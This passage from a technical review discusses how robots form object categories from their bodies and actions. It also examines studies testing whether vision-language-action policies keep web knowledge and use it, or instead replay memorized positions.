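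The simulation treats everything as rigid and dry. It classified an origami cup as a container, and the cup does hold sweets, but water would soak through it. Our candle would probably lose nearly all its sweets when tilted. But a dip in the wax around the wick might keep one, and with a threshold of zero, that one sweet would make the candle a container.

### Which categories would people recognize?

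People would recognize DeepSym's containers and spheres at once, since both groups have ordinary names. DeepSym also puts a can in different categories depending on whether it is upright or on its side. People know that a can on its side rolls in one direction, but they don't think standing it up makes it another kind of object. DeepSym's distinction is correct for affordances, which depend on the setting, but odd for object categories.

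The robot grouped cubes with upright cylinders only because of the three pokes it used to explore them. A person limited to those pokes might not separate them either. Some of the differences between cups at the sink also depended on the robot's actions. The small cups overflowed and the larger ones did not because the robot held each one under the tap for about ten seconds. If it had held them there longer, the boundary between the two groups would have moved.

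None of these categories is based on what an object is for. One of the ten Iowa containers was a bed riser, which people put under the leg of a bed to raise it. It can hold a block, so both the robot and the people who labelled the objects classed it as a container. The robot's categories matched the human labels partly because people had labelled the objects by the same affordance. If people had sorted the objects by established use, they would have put the bed riser in a different category.

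### Different bodies in the same kitchen

Two robots with the same list of actions may still form different categories if their bodies differ. A suction gripper holds an object by pumping air out from under a soft cup, so it needs a smooth surface without gaps. A two-finger gripper needs two sides it can close on. The table gives rough expectations for common designs.

| Object | Human hand | Two-finger gripper | Suction gripper |
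|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | easy, by the handle | easy, by the rim | possible, on a smooth side |
| Plate lying flat | easy, by the edge | hard, with no room for a finger underneath | easy, from above |
| Wicker basket | easy | easy, by the rim | impossible, because air leaks in |

The category of things a robot can pick up therefore includes the plate for one robot and the basket for another. Robots with other designs group kitchen objects differently again. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012), in *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition*, describe a fingerless gripper made of a bag filled with a material such as ground coffee. The robot presses the bag onto an object until it moulds to the shape, then pumps out the air so that the grains lock together. The bag moulds to a handle in the same way as to any other bump.

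In *Embodiment Matters*, Wright (2025) trained a model to predict where a hand and a two-finger gripper would each touch mugs, bottles, bowls, knives and scissors when picking them up. Including which body was involved as an input reduced the error by 25%. Without that input, a model must make the same prediction for both bodies, so it makes errors wherever they touch an object in different places. However, people operated the gripper remotely, so the data reflect where a person would put a gripper, which may not be where it works best.

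### Do vision-language models allow for the body?

A vision-language model learns mostly from material about people, so it might attribute human abilities to any robot. *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all since superseded. Given images of everyday scenes and a short description of a robot, the models listed the objects in view and what the robot could do with them. Six of the robots were cylinders half a metre tall, each with one ability: scooping, pushing, lifting, cutting, picking or collecting. The seventh was a humanoid with human abilities. The researchers had not yet built the tools for the cylinders, so the correct answers came from human judgement rather than trials.

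They scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines correct answers (TP), wrong inclusions (FP) and misses (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If a robot can push ten objects, and a model lists five of them plus one that the robot can't push, the score is 10 / (10 + 1 + 5), or about 0.63.

Gemini had the best average for the six cylinders, at 0.50. For the humanoid, Claude scored 0.53, GPT-5 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. So the models were not clearly worse at judging unfamiliar bodies than at judging a human-like one, though the humanoid's score covered only three abilities.

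For most abilities, the models seldom listed an object wrongly but often left out objects that the robot could have used. Jones and colleagues call this a conservative bias, which may be right, although the models had to produce a list and could have left out an object without judging it impossible to use. With the humanoid, the models suggested throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a stuffed toy, and lost marks for not mentioning pushing. They made fewer such suggestions for the cylinders, so real caution is more likely there. Even so, a brief description of the task raised the cylinders' scores by 0.03 to 0.10 in a preliminary test, so the models probably knew more than they had listed. A yes-or-no question about each object would show whether the models judged the omitted objects unusable.

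The models made the opposite error with lifting and cutting. The lifting robot could raise anything it could get underneath. It was half a metre tall, so it couldn't get underneath objects on the floor, but GPT-5 and Claude listed some anyway. ChatGPT-5.2 had similar trouble choosing sticks for a robot arm. The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic and wood, but the models listed a golf ball, a screwdriver and a paint pot. Golf balls and screwdriver handles often contain plastic, so not all of these answers are absurd.

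### When should a robot share the human category?

Hjelm and colleagues argue that people and robots can't be expected to connect words to experience in the same way "unless they are exactly identical in construction and experience". They conclude that people should not program robots that work in unstructured environments with symbol hierarchies derived from human senses and movements.

Differences between robot and human bodies make it harder in some cases for their concepts to match, but they don't rule it out. A robot's body plausibly affects how its categories connect to its senses, but concept alignment concerns which objects go together. The Iowa robot identified containers by the clatter of a block or the load on its joints, and still grouped the objects almost exactly as people did. People also differ in their bodies and experiences, yet they mostly agree on what a cup is.

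Whether a robot's category should match the human one depends on whose action it describes. When a person asks for something to drink from, the robot needs the human category. It has no mouth, and if it used its own category of things that hold water, it might bring a vase. It also needs the established category when someone asks it to post a letter. Where people's categories differ, the robot should follow the person who is asking. Griffith's thesis cites evidence that children in English-speaking homes retain a category for one thing being inside another, while children in Korean-speaking homes retain categories for tight and loose fit. A robot that sorts drawers for both families may need both sets of categories.

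A robot needs its own categories when it is choosing how to carry out a movement. A person can easily pick up a plate from a table, but a two-finger robot that treated the plate as easy to pick up would scrape at the edge and fail, so agreeing with people has no value in this case.

Most household requests involve both bodies. The objects that a robot could bring to a thirsty person are

{things the person can drink from} ∩ {things the robot can carry}

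Suppose the only clean drinking vessel is a glass that the robot's gripper can't hold. A robot that keeps human categories separate from those it learned from its own actions can report that there is a glass but that it can't lift it. A robot with only the human category might drop the glass, while one with only its own might report that there was nothing to drink from. Handing someone a mug also requires both kinds of knowledge, because the robot should hold the mug where its gripper works and leave the handle free.

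A robot can learn human categories through its own actions. In *Learning Relational Object Categories Using Behavioral Exploration and Multimodal Perception* (Sinapov, Schenck and Stoytchev, 2014), a robot explored 36 objects that differed in colour, weight and contents, and learned to apply labels that people provided. Some labels described single objects, and others pairs or whole groups. People set the boundaries between categories, and the robot learned how the objects on each side looked, sounded or felt to its sensors.

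Jones and colleagues want robots with different tools to work together, which would also require each robot to represent what the others can do. A robot that can only push doesn't need the category of things that can be cut for its own actions, but it does need that category if its job is to push such things towards a robot with a blade.

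## Whether object knowledge reaches a robot's movements

Suppose that someone asks a robot for something to drink from, and the arm picks up the mug-shaped candle. There are three possible explanations:

1. The model lacks the knowledge. Nothing in it represents the fact that the candle is solid.
2. The model has the knowledge, but the knowledge has no effect on the movement.
3. The model selected the can, but the arm missed it and closed on the candle.

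A success rate can't distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers can largely rule out the third by setting a task that needs very little skill. Linear probes then help separate the first from the second.

### Answering with a cube

*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko et al., 2026) presents a test of this kind called Act2Answer. It turns picture questions from existing tests of vision-language models into tasks for a simulated robot arm. Two pictures lie on a table, and the instruction tells the robot to put a cube on one of them, such as the picture of a sheep or the one with the drier grass. The test has 1,720 questions in 12 categories, and the robot gets each question twice, with the pictures swapped, for a total of 3,440 trials.

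A trial is a success if the cube ends up close enough to the correct picture. A robot that guesses should succeed about half the time. With 300 trials in a category, luck alone can move the score by about

1.96 × √(0.25/300) ≈ 0.057

so the researchers treat anything between roughly 44% and 56% as chance. The celebrity category has only 140 trials, so its range is wider, from 42% to 58%.

The study tested seven vision-language-action models. For comparison, nine vision-language models were given the same kind of scene and answered in text. The table shows two of these, Prismatic and PaliGemma, next to the policies that developers made from them, OpenVLA and π₀ respectively. The last column is Magma, a policy trained on robot data mixed with ordinary pictures and text.

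| Category | Prismatic (text) | OpenVLA | PaliGemma (text) | π₀ | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96% | 89% | 47% | 86% | 89% |
| Shape | 85% | 64% | 48% | 49% | 81% |
| Clock times | 96% | 49% | 51% | 48% | 77% |
| Celebrities | 99% | 50% | 48% | 38% | 94% |
| Living things | 82% | 52% | 49% | 45% | 77% |
| Emotions | 82% | 48% | 53% | 51% | 72% |
| States of objects | 61% | 49% | 52% | 48% | 59% |
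| Symmetry | 67% | 45% | 49% | 46% | 37% |
| Counting | 52% | 48% | 49% | 50% | 51% |

Knowledge of colour survived robot training. The arm put the cube in the right place in 86% to 89% of the colour trials, so poor motor control doesn't explain most of the other failures. OpenVLA was at chance on clock times, celebrities and living things, although Prismatic did well on all three. The other policies mostly followed the same pattern. Magma was the main exception, but it also failed at symmetry and counting. Prismatic was near chance on counting before robot training, so OpenVLA's low score there isn't evidence that it lost the ability.

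Poor aim could still make the scores understate π₀'s knowledge a little, because a cube that lands on neither picture counts as a wrong answer. π₀ must have reached one of the pictures in at least 86% of the colour trials. If it did so equally often in the other categories, a score of 50% would mean it chose correctly in at most 58% of the trials where it reached a picture. Even 58% is far below Prismatic's text scores in most categories.

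On symmetry, a policy called SpatialVLA scored 90% with the correct picture on one side and 0% with it on the other, so it evidently favoured one side whatever the pictures showed. Without swapping the pictures, the test could have made it look either very good at the task or completely unable to do it.

Kachaev and colleagues found that policies with continued training on pictures and text did better on average than those trained mainly on robot data. The difference comes mostly from Magma, which averaged 72% over the 12 categories, and Xiaomi's policy, which averaged 62%. InternVLA-M1 also had this training but averaged 56%, the same as SpatialVLA, which didn't have it. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

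### What the cube test leaves out

The researchers list affordances among the kinds of knowledge a robot needs, but none of their 12 test categories covers them, so the evidence about function is indirect. A policy might well lose its knowledge of celebrities and still represent what mugs are for, since robot recordings contain many mugs and few celebrities. An experimenter could easily add the missing category by laying out photographs of an empty can and a wax mug and asking the robot to put the cube on the one that would hold coffee.

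The other difficulty is that PaliGemma scored about chance, between 47% and 53%, in every category. This included colour, on which π₀ scored 86% after robot training. Presumably PaliGemma can tell red from blue but couldn't handle this kind of question. Whatever the reason, a loss can't be measured from a baseline of chance, so the test can't show what π₀ or any other policy built on PaliGemma has forgotten.

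OpenVLA and Prismatic are a better comparison, but Prismatic answered in text and OpenVLA answered by moving a cube. The form of the question can affect scores a lot. When the researchers reworded the text question as an instruction to put a cube somewhere, Qwen3-8B, a vision-language model, fell from 86% to 55% on emotions. Most other scores fell much less, so wording probably explains only part of the gap between OpenVLA and Prismatic.

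*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) used the same pair in an earlier test called VL-Think. A simulated robot had to put a carrot on the board that showed a named colour, sign or symbol. The carrot always lay where the arm could grasp it.

| What the board showed | Prismatic (text) | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69% | 69% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% |
| Public information sign | 62% | 24% |
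| Weather symbol | 62% | 32% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% |
| Arrow direction | 47% | 26% |
| Odd or even number | 45% | 43% |
| Laundry symbol | 37% | 30% |

The text question offered three positions, so guessing would probably be right about a third of the time. If so, OpenVLA was near or below chance on at least half of the eight tasks. The researchers suggest that policies lose knowledge of things missing from robot data and keep colour because it helps with control. This is plausible, but Act2Answer isn't independent support for it. Act2Answer has some of the same authors, takes its colour, traffic and public-sign questions from VL-Think, and includes the same two models.

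The VL-Think team also showed the models photographs of cups, bottles and knives and plotted the embeddings of the objects' names. In Prismatic the three kinds of object formed separate clusters, while in OpenVLA they overlapped heavily. Household objects are closer to our question than traffic signs are. But the plot reduces thousands of numbers per object to two, so clusters that overlap in the plot may still be separable in the model.

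### Looking for the answer inside the policy

OpenVLA may still represent which picture is correct even if it can't put the cube on it. Kachaev and colleagues tested this by training a separate linear probe on each layer to predict which side had the correct picture, using four Act2Answer categories: attributes, states, emotions and counting. Probes on the middle layers of the vision-language part often scored above chance, and accuracy fell towards the layers that produce the movement.

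The researchers summarise this with a retention score, which compares the best probe in the part that produces movements with the best probe in the vision-language part:

retention = (best action probe − chance) / (best vision-language probe − chance)

For π₀ the best probes averaged 55.40% and 64.99%, and chance is 50%:

retention = (55.40 − 50) / (64.99 − 50) = 5.40 / 14.99 ≈ 0.36

So about a third of the readable signal remained in the part of π₀ that moves the arm. The formula printed in the article repeats the action term in the denominator, which would make every score close to 1, but the published scores fit the version of the formula given above.

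| Policy | Best vision-language probe | Best action probe | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magma | 75.2% | 72.6% | 0.87 |
| Xiaomi's policy | 68.0% | 65.0% | 0.82 |
| SpatialVLA | 65.7% | 62.6% | 0.78 |
| OpenVLA | 68.7% | 64.6% | 0.77 |
| SmolVLA | 63.2% | 57.7% | 0.58 |
| π₀ | 65.0% | 55.4% | 0.36 |

OpenVLA's arm performed at chance in all four categories, although a probe could read the correct side from the model's action part about 65% of the time. This fits the second explanation, that the policy contains some object knowledge that doesn't guide the arm's movements. But even the best vision-language probe was right only 69% of the time, so much of the knowledge may be missing or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

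π₀'s score is less certain than it looks. Each figure is the best result from many layers, and the best of many guesses tends to come out a little above 50%. Its action part may have retained almost nothing.

### Adapting to an object or replaying a movement

A robot can succeed with a new object because it has adjusted to the object, or because a movement from its training happens to work. Xu (2026) tried to tell these apart in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* by probing seven policies for information about objects and then making some objects heavier.

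The probes covered 12 properties of objects from two collections of real robot recordings, with 200 objects from one and 88 from the other. Five properties were physical: mass, fragility, deformability, friction and size. The rest were material, sound, price, colour, usual location, broad category (such as food or tool), and whether people throw the object away after one use. GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, and where human reference data existed, the labels agreed with it 79% to 97% of the time. Function was not among the properties, and the closest to it were broad category and disposability.

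On average, Xu could read every property better than chance, whether from the object's name in the instruction, the camera images or the movement part. But physical properties were among the hardest to read. These are some of the results for the object's name:

| Property | Percentage points above chance |
|---|---|
| Broad category | 41 |
| Material | 37 |
| Sound | 31 |
| Price | 30 |
| Mass | 19 |
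| Fragility | 19 |

The gap between category and mass is partly due to the scoring. The mass probe picked the heavier of two objects, so it could score at most 50 points above chance. The category probe chose among several labels. If there were ten, its maximum would be 90 points above chance, and the probes would have achieved 46% of the maximum for category and 38% for mass. Sound and price are fairer comparisons with mass because their probes also ranked pairs of objects, and both still scored well above mass. Less accurate labels for mass may explain some of that difference, since GPT-4.1's labels matched the reference data 84% of the time for mass and 96% for sound.

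Xu also probed the vision-language models that developers had built the policies from. This avoids the problem with PaliGemma, the source of three of the seven policies, because a probe doesn't need the model to answer a question. After robot training, 11 of the 12 properties were harder to read from the object's name. Probe scores fell by 10 points for fragility, 8 for mass and 7 for deformability. From the camera images, however, scores rose by 8 points for mass and 3 for fragility. Xu reports these changes only as averages over all the policies, so they don't show how any one policy changed. Still, the gains from camera images suggest that robot training doesn't simply remove knowledge of objects.

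### Lifting a full carton

Xu ran the second part in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. Six policies picked up containers that Xu had made heavier without changing their shape, such as a milk carton that went from 31.7 to 308.9 grams. In 13 tasks, the container was closed and only the instruction indicated the change, by asking for "the full carton of milk". In the other ten, the instruction stayed the same and the robot could see coffee or soup in an open mug or bowl.

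People lift heavier things later and more slowly. To see whether the policies did anything similar, Xu compared the ten movement commands that followed each grasp:

R = (average difference between original and full trials) / (average difference between repeats of the same condition)

An R of 1 means that filling the container changed the commands no more than repeating the same trial did. The table gives R for the vertical part of the movement.

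| Policy | Instruction says "full" | Contents visible |
|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| π₀.₅ | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| π₀-FAST | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| SmolVLA | 1.38 | 0.98 |
| VLA-JEPA | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| OpenVLA | 1.05 | 1.03 |

Most values are close to 1. SmolVLA lifted more slowly when the instruction included the word "full", but it slowed down just as much when the word was "empty" and the carton was as light as before. It also slowed down when "carton of milk" replaced "milk", so it was reacting to the new wording and not to the weight. π₀-FAST and VLA-JEPA changed their lifting speed when the contents were visible, but they lifted the heavier object faster.

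SmolVLA's success rate fell from 71% to 12% when the instruction named a full container, and OpenVLA's fell from 81% to 49%. Most of that drop came from the new wording, since the extra weight lowered no policy's success rate by more than another 8 points. When the contents were visible, π₀-FAST's success rate fell from 93% to 74%. Xu's tests can't separate the effects of appearance and weight on that drop, because they didn't include a mug that looked full but weighed the same as before.

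Xu concludes that policies represent physical properties weakly and don't reliably use them to adapt. The evidence for this is good for weight in these tasks, but the test was demanding. The simulator gives every object the same low density, so nothing in the LIBERO training data was heavy for its size, and the policies had no practice in lifting a full carton differently. Lifting a heavier object in the same way also isn't always a mistake, if the arm is strong enough. Xu attributes the result to demonstrations that mostly record whether a task succeeded, which do little to teach a policy a separate movement for a heavy or fragile object.

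The same reasoning applies to function, though Xu didn't test it, since recordings of an arm picking up a mug contain nothing about drinking.

### Movements tied to places

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested for replay more directly in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They recorded a policy's internal activity during one task, then gave the same policy a different task in a different scene and overwrote part of its activity with the recording at every step. The arm should have reached for a cup in the new scene if the recorded activity stood for something like "pick up the cup", or followed the old path if the activity stood for a path through space.

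π₀.₅ followed the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 trials. On a real arm, the researchers moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres before inserting the recording. The arm closed its gripper once and released at the recorded position in all 50 runs, with the wrong block or with nothing in its grip.

This result is less decisive than it sounds, because the researchers overwrote layers very near the output, where any policy has to specify positions, even one that chose its target by understanding what the object is for. The effect was also far from universal. The figures for SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 were 52.1% and 57.0%, and 50% would mean that the movement was no more like the old task than the new one.

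Grant and colleagues also cite a 2025 test that involved no such interference. Slight changes in the objects' positions reduced OpenVLA and π₀ to 0% success on LIBERO tasks, and π₀.₅ succeeded at most 38% of the time. A policy that had learned to reach for the mug wherever it was should have done better. Together, the results make replay a good explanation for much of what π₀.₅ does on LIBERO, but they don't show that robot policies in general work this way.

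### Knowledge that stops short of the arm

Several other experiments support the second explanation by finding information that a policy encodes but doesn't act on. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the object named in the instruction but kept the scene the same. Linear probes could decode the new target almost perfectly from π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7, but both policies mostly kept picking up the old one.

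They also examined how π₀.₅ represents instructions. Before fine-tuning, instructions that named the same object had similar representations. Afterwards, in the middle layers, instructions for the same scene had similar representations instead, although a probe could still identify the object. Fine-tuning can therefore change which similarities stand out without deleting information about the object, so OpenVLA's blurred clusters of cups, bottles and knives do not necessarily mean that it has lost the distinctions between them.

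However, a probe can easily recover the word "milk" from the representation of a sentence that contains it. The result therefore shows that the object's name reached the policy, but not that the policy represents what the object is for.

Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) call this problem the semantic-action gap in *STAGE*. When they swapped the target's name, they could recover the new target in 100% of cases, but their measure of how much OpenVLA's movements responded reached only 6.8%. When they swapped the target's described position, the figures were 95.8% and 7.7%.

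A policy that writes down a correct plan may not follow it. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (*Says Left, Reaches Right*, 2026) studied G0.5, which writes a short plan, such as reaching for a door handle with the right gripper, and then produces the movement. Editing the internal activity that represents "left" and "right" changed the side in 88% of the plans that named one, but redirected none of 35 reaches. Replacing the word in the original instruction redirected 29% of them. So the plan and the movement both depended on the instruction, but the movement depended very little on the plan. The researchers traced this to two kinds of layer, one supplying mainly the words and the other mainly the movements. They studied only one model and decoded its movements without running them on a robot. Still, if G0.5 wrote that it was going to fetch the can because the candle is solid, that would be weak evidence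 about where the arm would go.

Policies also differ in how knowledge reaches their movements. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked access to the instruction while policies were generating movements. OpenVLA's success rate fell to zero on all four sets of LIBERO tasks. π₀.₅ still succeeded in at least 96% of trials on three of the sets, though it fell to 39% on the set with the longest tasks. The instruction can still affect π₀.₅ at an earlier stage, by changing how it represents the images. When the researchers blocked this earlier exchange between instruction and images instead, its success rate fell to between 0% and 77%. A finding about how one policy loses knowledge may therefore not apply to another.

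### Does robot training erase what a model has learned?

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, tested π₀ at intervals during 30,000 steps of fine-tuning on LIBERO. They measured how well its internal representations of movements could be matched with the right instruction. They describe this as grouping by intention, but "intention" here means only the task in the instruction, such as stacking a dish, not a person's purpose or an object's function.

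At the start, matching was correct 62.74% of the time. It fell sharply early in fine-tuning, partly recovered, fell again, and never returned to its starting level. Meanwhile, success on familiar tasks kept rising. Success on altered versions of the tasks rose and then fell, much as the matching did. Across six checkpoints the rank correlation between the two was 0.943:

1 − 6 × 2 / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.943

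With six checkpoints, this means the two rankings were identical except that two neighbouring checkpoints were swapped. Agreement this close would be unlikely by chance, but six snapshots of a single training run are weak evidence, and both measures could depend on something else that changed during training.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It describes policies that learned ten LIBERO tasks one after another. After each new task, the researchers retested the old ones and calculated the average drop in success rate. A policy that went from 90% to 20% on an old task, for instance, would have a drop of 0.70.

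While learning each new task, the policies also rehearsed stored examples of the old ones. With a fifth of the old data, π₀ and GR00T N1.5 forgot almost nothing; their average drops were −0.016 and 0.027. Three smaller policies without large-scale pretraining had drops of 0.127 to 0.245. Without rehearsal, the large policies forgot a lot, and on one set of tasks the drop was 0.696 for π₀ and 0.752 for GR00T N1.5.

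Even then, the old skills may not have been lost completely. In a separate experiment with very little rehearsal, the researchers took the vision-language part of π₀ after it had learned a further task and retrained it on the earlier one. It regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a small policy needed 33% to 187%. The quick recovery suggests that π₀ had kept something useful, though not necessarily the old skill. The tasks within each set are similar, and a large pretrained model may just be better at using what it learned from the later task.

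These findings conflict much less than the papers' titles suggest. The continual-learning experiments tested whether a policy could still do earlier robot tasks, and they found little forgetting only when the policy rehearsed those tasks. Act2Answer and VL-Think tested knowledge from the web, such as clock times and traffic signs, which ordinary robot training doesn't rehearse. The loss of that knowledge is expected, because π₀ and GR00T forgot heavily without rehearsal. Knowledge of colour may have survived because robot instructions often mention colours, so robot training rehearses it. The RT-2 team kept web examples in the training mix, which similarly rehearses web knowledge.

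Researchers disagree about what "forgetting" means. The VL-Think team describes OpenVLA as having lost knowledge, but the rapid recovery of old skills and the probes of π₀.₅ show that a policy can fail at a task and still hold relevant information. To help settle this for object knowledge, researchers could briefly retrain OpenVLA to tell a can that holds water from a wax mug that doesn't, then do the same with a similar model that had never learned from web data. If OpenVLA learned much faster, it probably still had some of what Prismatic had learned about cans and mugs.

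## Misread instructions and unsafe handling

Mistaken categories could plausibly lead a robot to do harm. A metal fork and a silver-coloured plastic one look alike, but only the metal one is likely to spark in a microwave, and a robot that grouped them by looks might heat either. The general argument runs as follows:

1. The robot groups objects by their looks.
2. What a person wants, and what is dangerous, often depends on an object's function or affordances.
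3. For some objects, looks point to one answer and function to another.
4. The robot's grouping determines which object it takes and how it handles it.
5. So the robot will sometimes take the wrong object, or handle the right one dangerously.

The conclusion follows, and the forks are enough to establish the second and third premises. The first and fourth are claims about actual robots. The usual evidence for them is that a robot made a mistake, but a mistake can have many causes. Suppose that someone wants a drink, a can and a mug-shaped candle are on the table, and the arm picks up the candle. An experimenter could find out why by changing one thing and repeating the trial:

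| Possible cause | Change | What the arm should do next |
|---|---|---|
| It groups objects by looks | Move the candle | Follow the candle |
| It did not detect the can | Put the can in clear view | Take the can |
| It memorized a position | Put a brick where the candle was | Take the brick |
| It disregards the instruction | Ask for something to build with, with a brick on the table | Take the candle again |
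| Its control is poor | Space the objects further apart | Take the can |

A robot that had failed to detect the can would also follow the candle, so the first result is good evidence of grouping by looks only if the robot can fetch the can when asked for it by name.

### Small changes to familiar tasks

Many policies succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for shifts in the objects' positions too small to notice. A policy can therefore do well by repeating what it did in training.

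Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of the tasks at a time and tested ten policies. These are the success rates for four of them:

| Policy | Original tasks | New camera angle | New starting pose of the arm | Reworded instruction | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 77.1% |
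| π₀ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 70.4% |
| π₀-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 70.3% |

The largest drops in performance have little to do with object categories. A mug keeps its shape and its use when the camera moves, so failure after such a change is not evidence that a policy groups objects by appearance or by function.

Rewording the instructions lowered success less than most of the other changes did, and Fei and colleagues suspected that some policies were hardly using the words. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on the tasks that involve picking up different objects, and much worse only on the longest tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

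Success collapsed when every image was black, so the policies did use their cameras. But they may not have used them to find the right object. Extra objects on the table made little difference to five of the ten policies, and Fei and colleagues take this as evidence that these policies focus on the target. A policy that reaches for a remembered place would also be unaffected by objects elsewhere, but it would fail when the target moved. Moving the target did reduce success sharply.

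Zhou and colleagues made more drastic changes to a task in which the robot puts salad dressing in a basket:

- They put alphabet soup where the dressing had been, and the arm picked up the soup.
- They removed the dressing, and the arm closed on empty air.
- They replaced the instruction with "xxx", and the arm fetched the dressing anyway.

The robot may have treated all groceries as the same kind of thing, but that can't fully explain the soup result, because the arm also reached for the spot when nothing was there.

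A robot that categorizes objects by appearance should find the dressing at the other end of the table, though it might confuse it with a similar bottle. If the robot has memorized a position instead, it would take a brick from the usual spot and miss the dressing beside it. The measurements fit memorized positions better. OpenVLA and π₀ never succeeded once the target had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, and π₀.₅ never succeeded beyond about 0.4.

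### Asking for another object on the table

In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues, whose probes could read a newly named target from two policies, reported how robot arms behaved when the instruction changed. In the simulated tests, the scene stayed the same while the new instruction named a different object that the robot could see and reach. Two of the four policies were world-action models, which also learn to predict what the camera will see next.

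| Policy | Success with the original request | Success with the new request | Went for the old target after the new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 98.2% | 11.5% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | 100% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6% | 1.3% | 96.3% |

On real robot arms, π₀.₅ fetched the requested object in 5.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 3.3%. Poor control can't explain most of these failures, because the arms usually picked up the old target without difficulty. Confusion between similar objects isn't a good explanation either, because the arms went to the old target whichever object the instruction named.

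Jiang and colleagues also replaced the nouns in the instructions with random ones, or the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. They then measured how often the policies still completed the original task. These are the results for the two vision-language-action models:

| LIBERO task set | π₀.₅: original | Random nouns | Random sentence | GR00T N1.7: original | Random nouns | Random sentence |
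|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 99.0% | 66.4% | 97.7% | 96.6% | 53.2% |
| Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% | 98.5% | 94.4% | 52.8% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% | 97.5% | 75.2% | 4.0% |
| Long | 92.4% | 94.2% | 78.6% | 94.4% | 87.4% | 59.6% |

The results differ on the Goal tasks because all ten take place in the same scene. The robot can't infer the task from the scene, so a policy without useful instructions should succeed at most about 10% of the time. With random sentences, both policies scored close to 10% or lower. With the original instructions, they scored about 98%, so they can use language when the scene doesn't identify the task.

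Even on the Goal tasks, though, both policies succeeded at least three quarters of the time when the instructions used the wrong nouns, presumably by relying on the verb and the rest of the sentence. If a policy can succeed without the word "bowl", its success is very weak evidence of what it has learned about bowls.

### The place where an object used to be

A policy can also respond to an object's name and still go to the wrong place. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) recorded where the gripper first closed in five tasks and found two shortcuts among six policies. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA followed a scene shortcut. When the instruction named a new object, the arm still went to the location from the scene's original task. The three π policies mostly followed an instruction shortcut, going to where the newly named object had stood during training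 even though it now stood somewhere else.

The results for π₀.₅ don't fully agree with those of Jiang and colleagues, who found that it usually went for the old target. The two studies may have used different versions of the policy or different pairs of objects. The old target may also have sometimes been where the requested object was in training, so that both shortcuts would lead to the same object.

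Zhang and colleagues then tested whether π₀.₅ could still locate the moved object. They measured attention, the weight that one part of a model's input receives when the model processes another part. When they moved a wine bottle, attention from its name shifted to the new position, but the arm still mostly went to the old one.

An instruction can affect π₀.₅ through the images or directly through the movement, and the researchers blocked one route at a time in 200 trials with moved objects:

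| Route blocked | Trials in which the arm reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Neither | 29 of 200 |
| Instruction to images | 0 of 200 |
| Instruction to movement | 64 of 200 |

So π₀.₅ uses what it sees to find the object, but the direct route often sends the arm back to the old place. The conflict doesn't show in familiar scenes because both routes lead to the same spot. When the direct route was blocked in those scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials.

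The researchers also strengthened the visual route and removed the effect of the direct route while the policy was running, without further training. On the ten-task version of this test, the policy's success rate rose from 22.0% to 52.6% for reaching the moved object and from 16.6% to 40.8% for completing the task. The changes improved performance by helping the policy use an object's current position, and added no information about what the object was for.

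*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) addressed the same problem through training data. They generated 132,610 demonstrations with the objects and furniture rearranged, and gave the policy a list of the objects in view and their positions. RageVLA averaged 0.72 on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 0.53 for π₀.₅, the best earlier model on the benchmark's leaderboard. On the tests that move objects or change the task, it averaged 0.55, while earlier models averaged between 0.00 and 0.11.

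The gap on changed tasks is smaller than those averages suggest. Scores depend on the instruction given, and π₀.₅ scored 0.26 instead of 0.01 in an independent test with the same instructions as RageVLA, which scored 0.52. Still, RageVLA's success on one set of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the positions on the list without changing the camera images, so it clearly relied on object positions. Much of the earlier failure therefore seems to have come from the link between objects and places in the training data.

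### Objects that look alike

He, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that robots confuse objects because of how they look, in *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation*. They tested a system that writes code to control a simulated arm and uses GPT-4o to identify which object in the scene matches the one it needs. They examined the failures in one task by hand and attributed about 60% to incorrect image recognition. In many of these, GPT-4o had chosen the second-best match.

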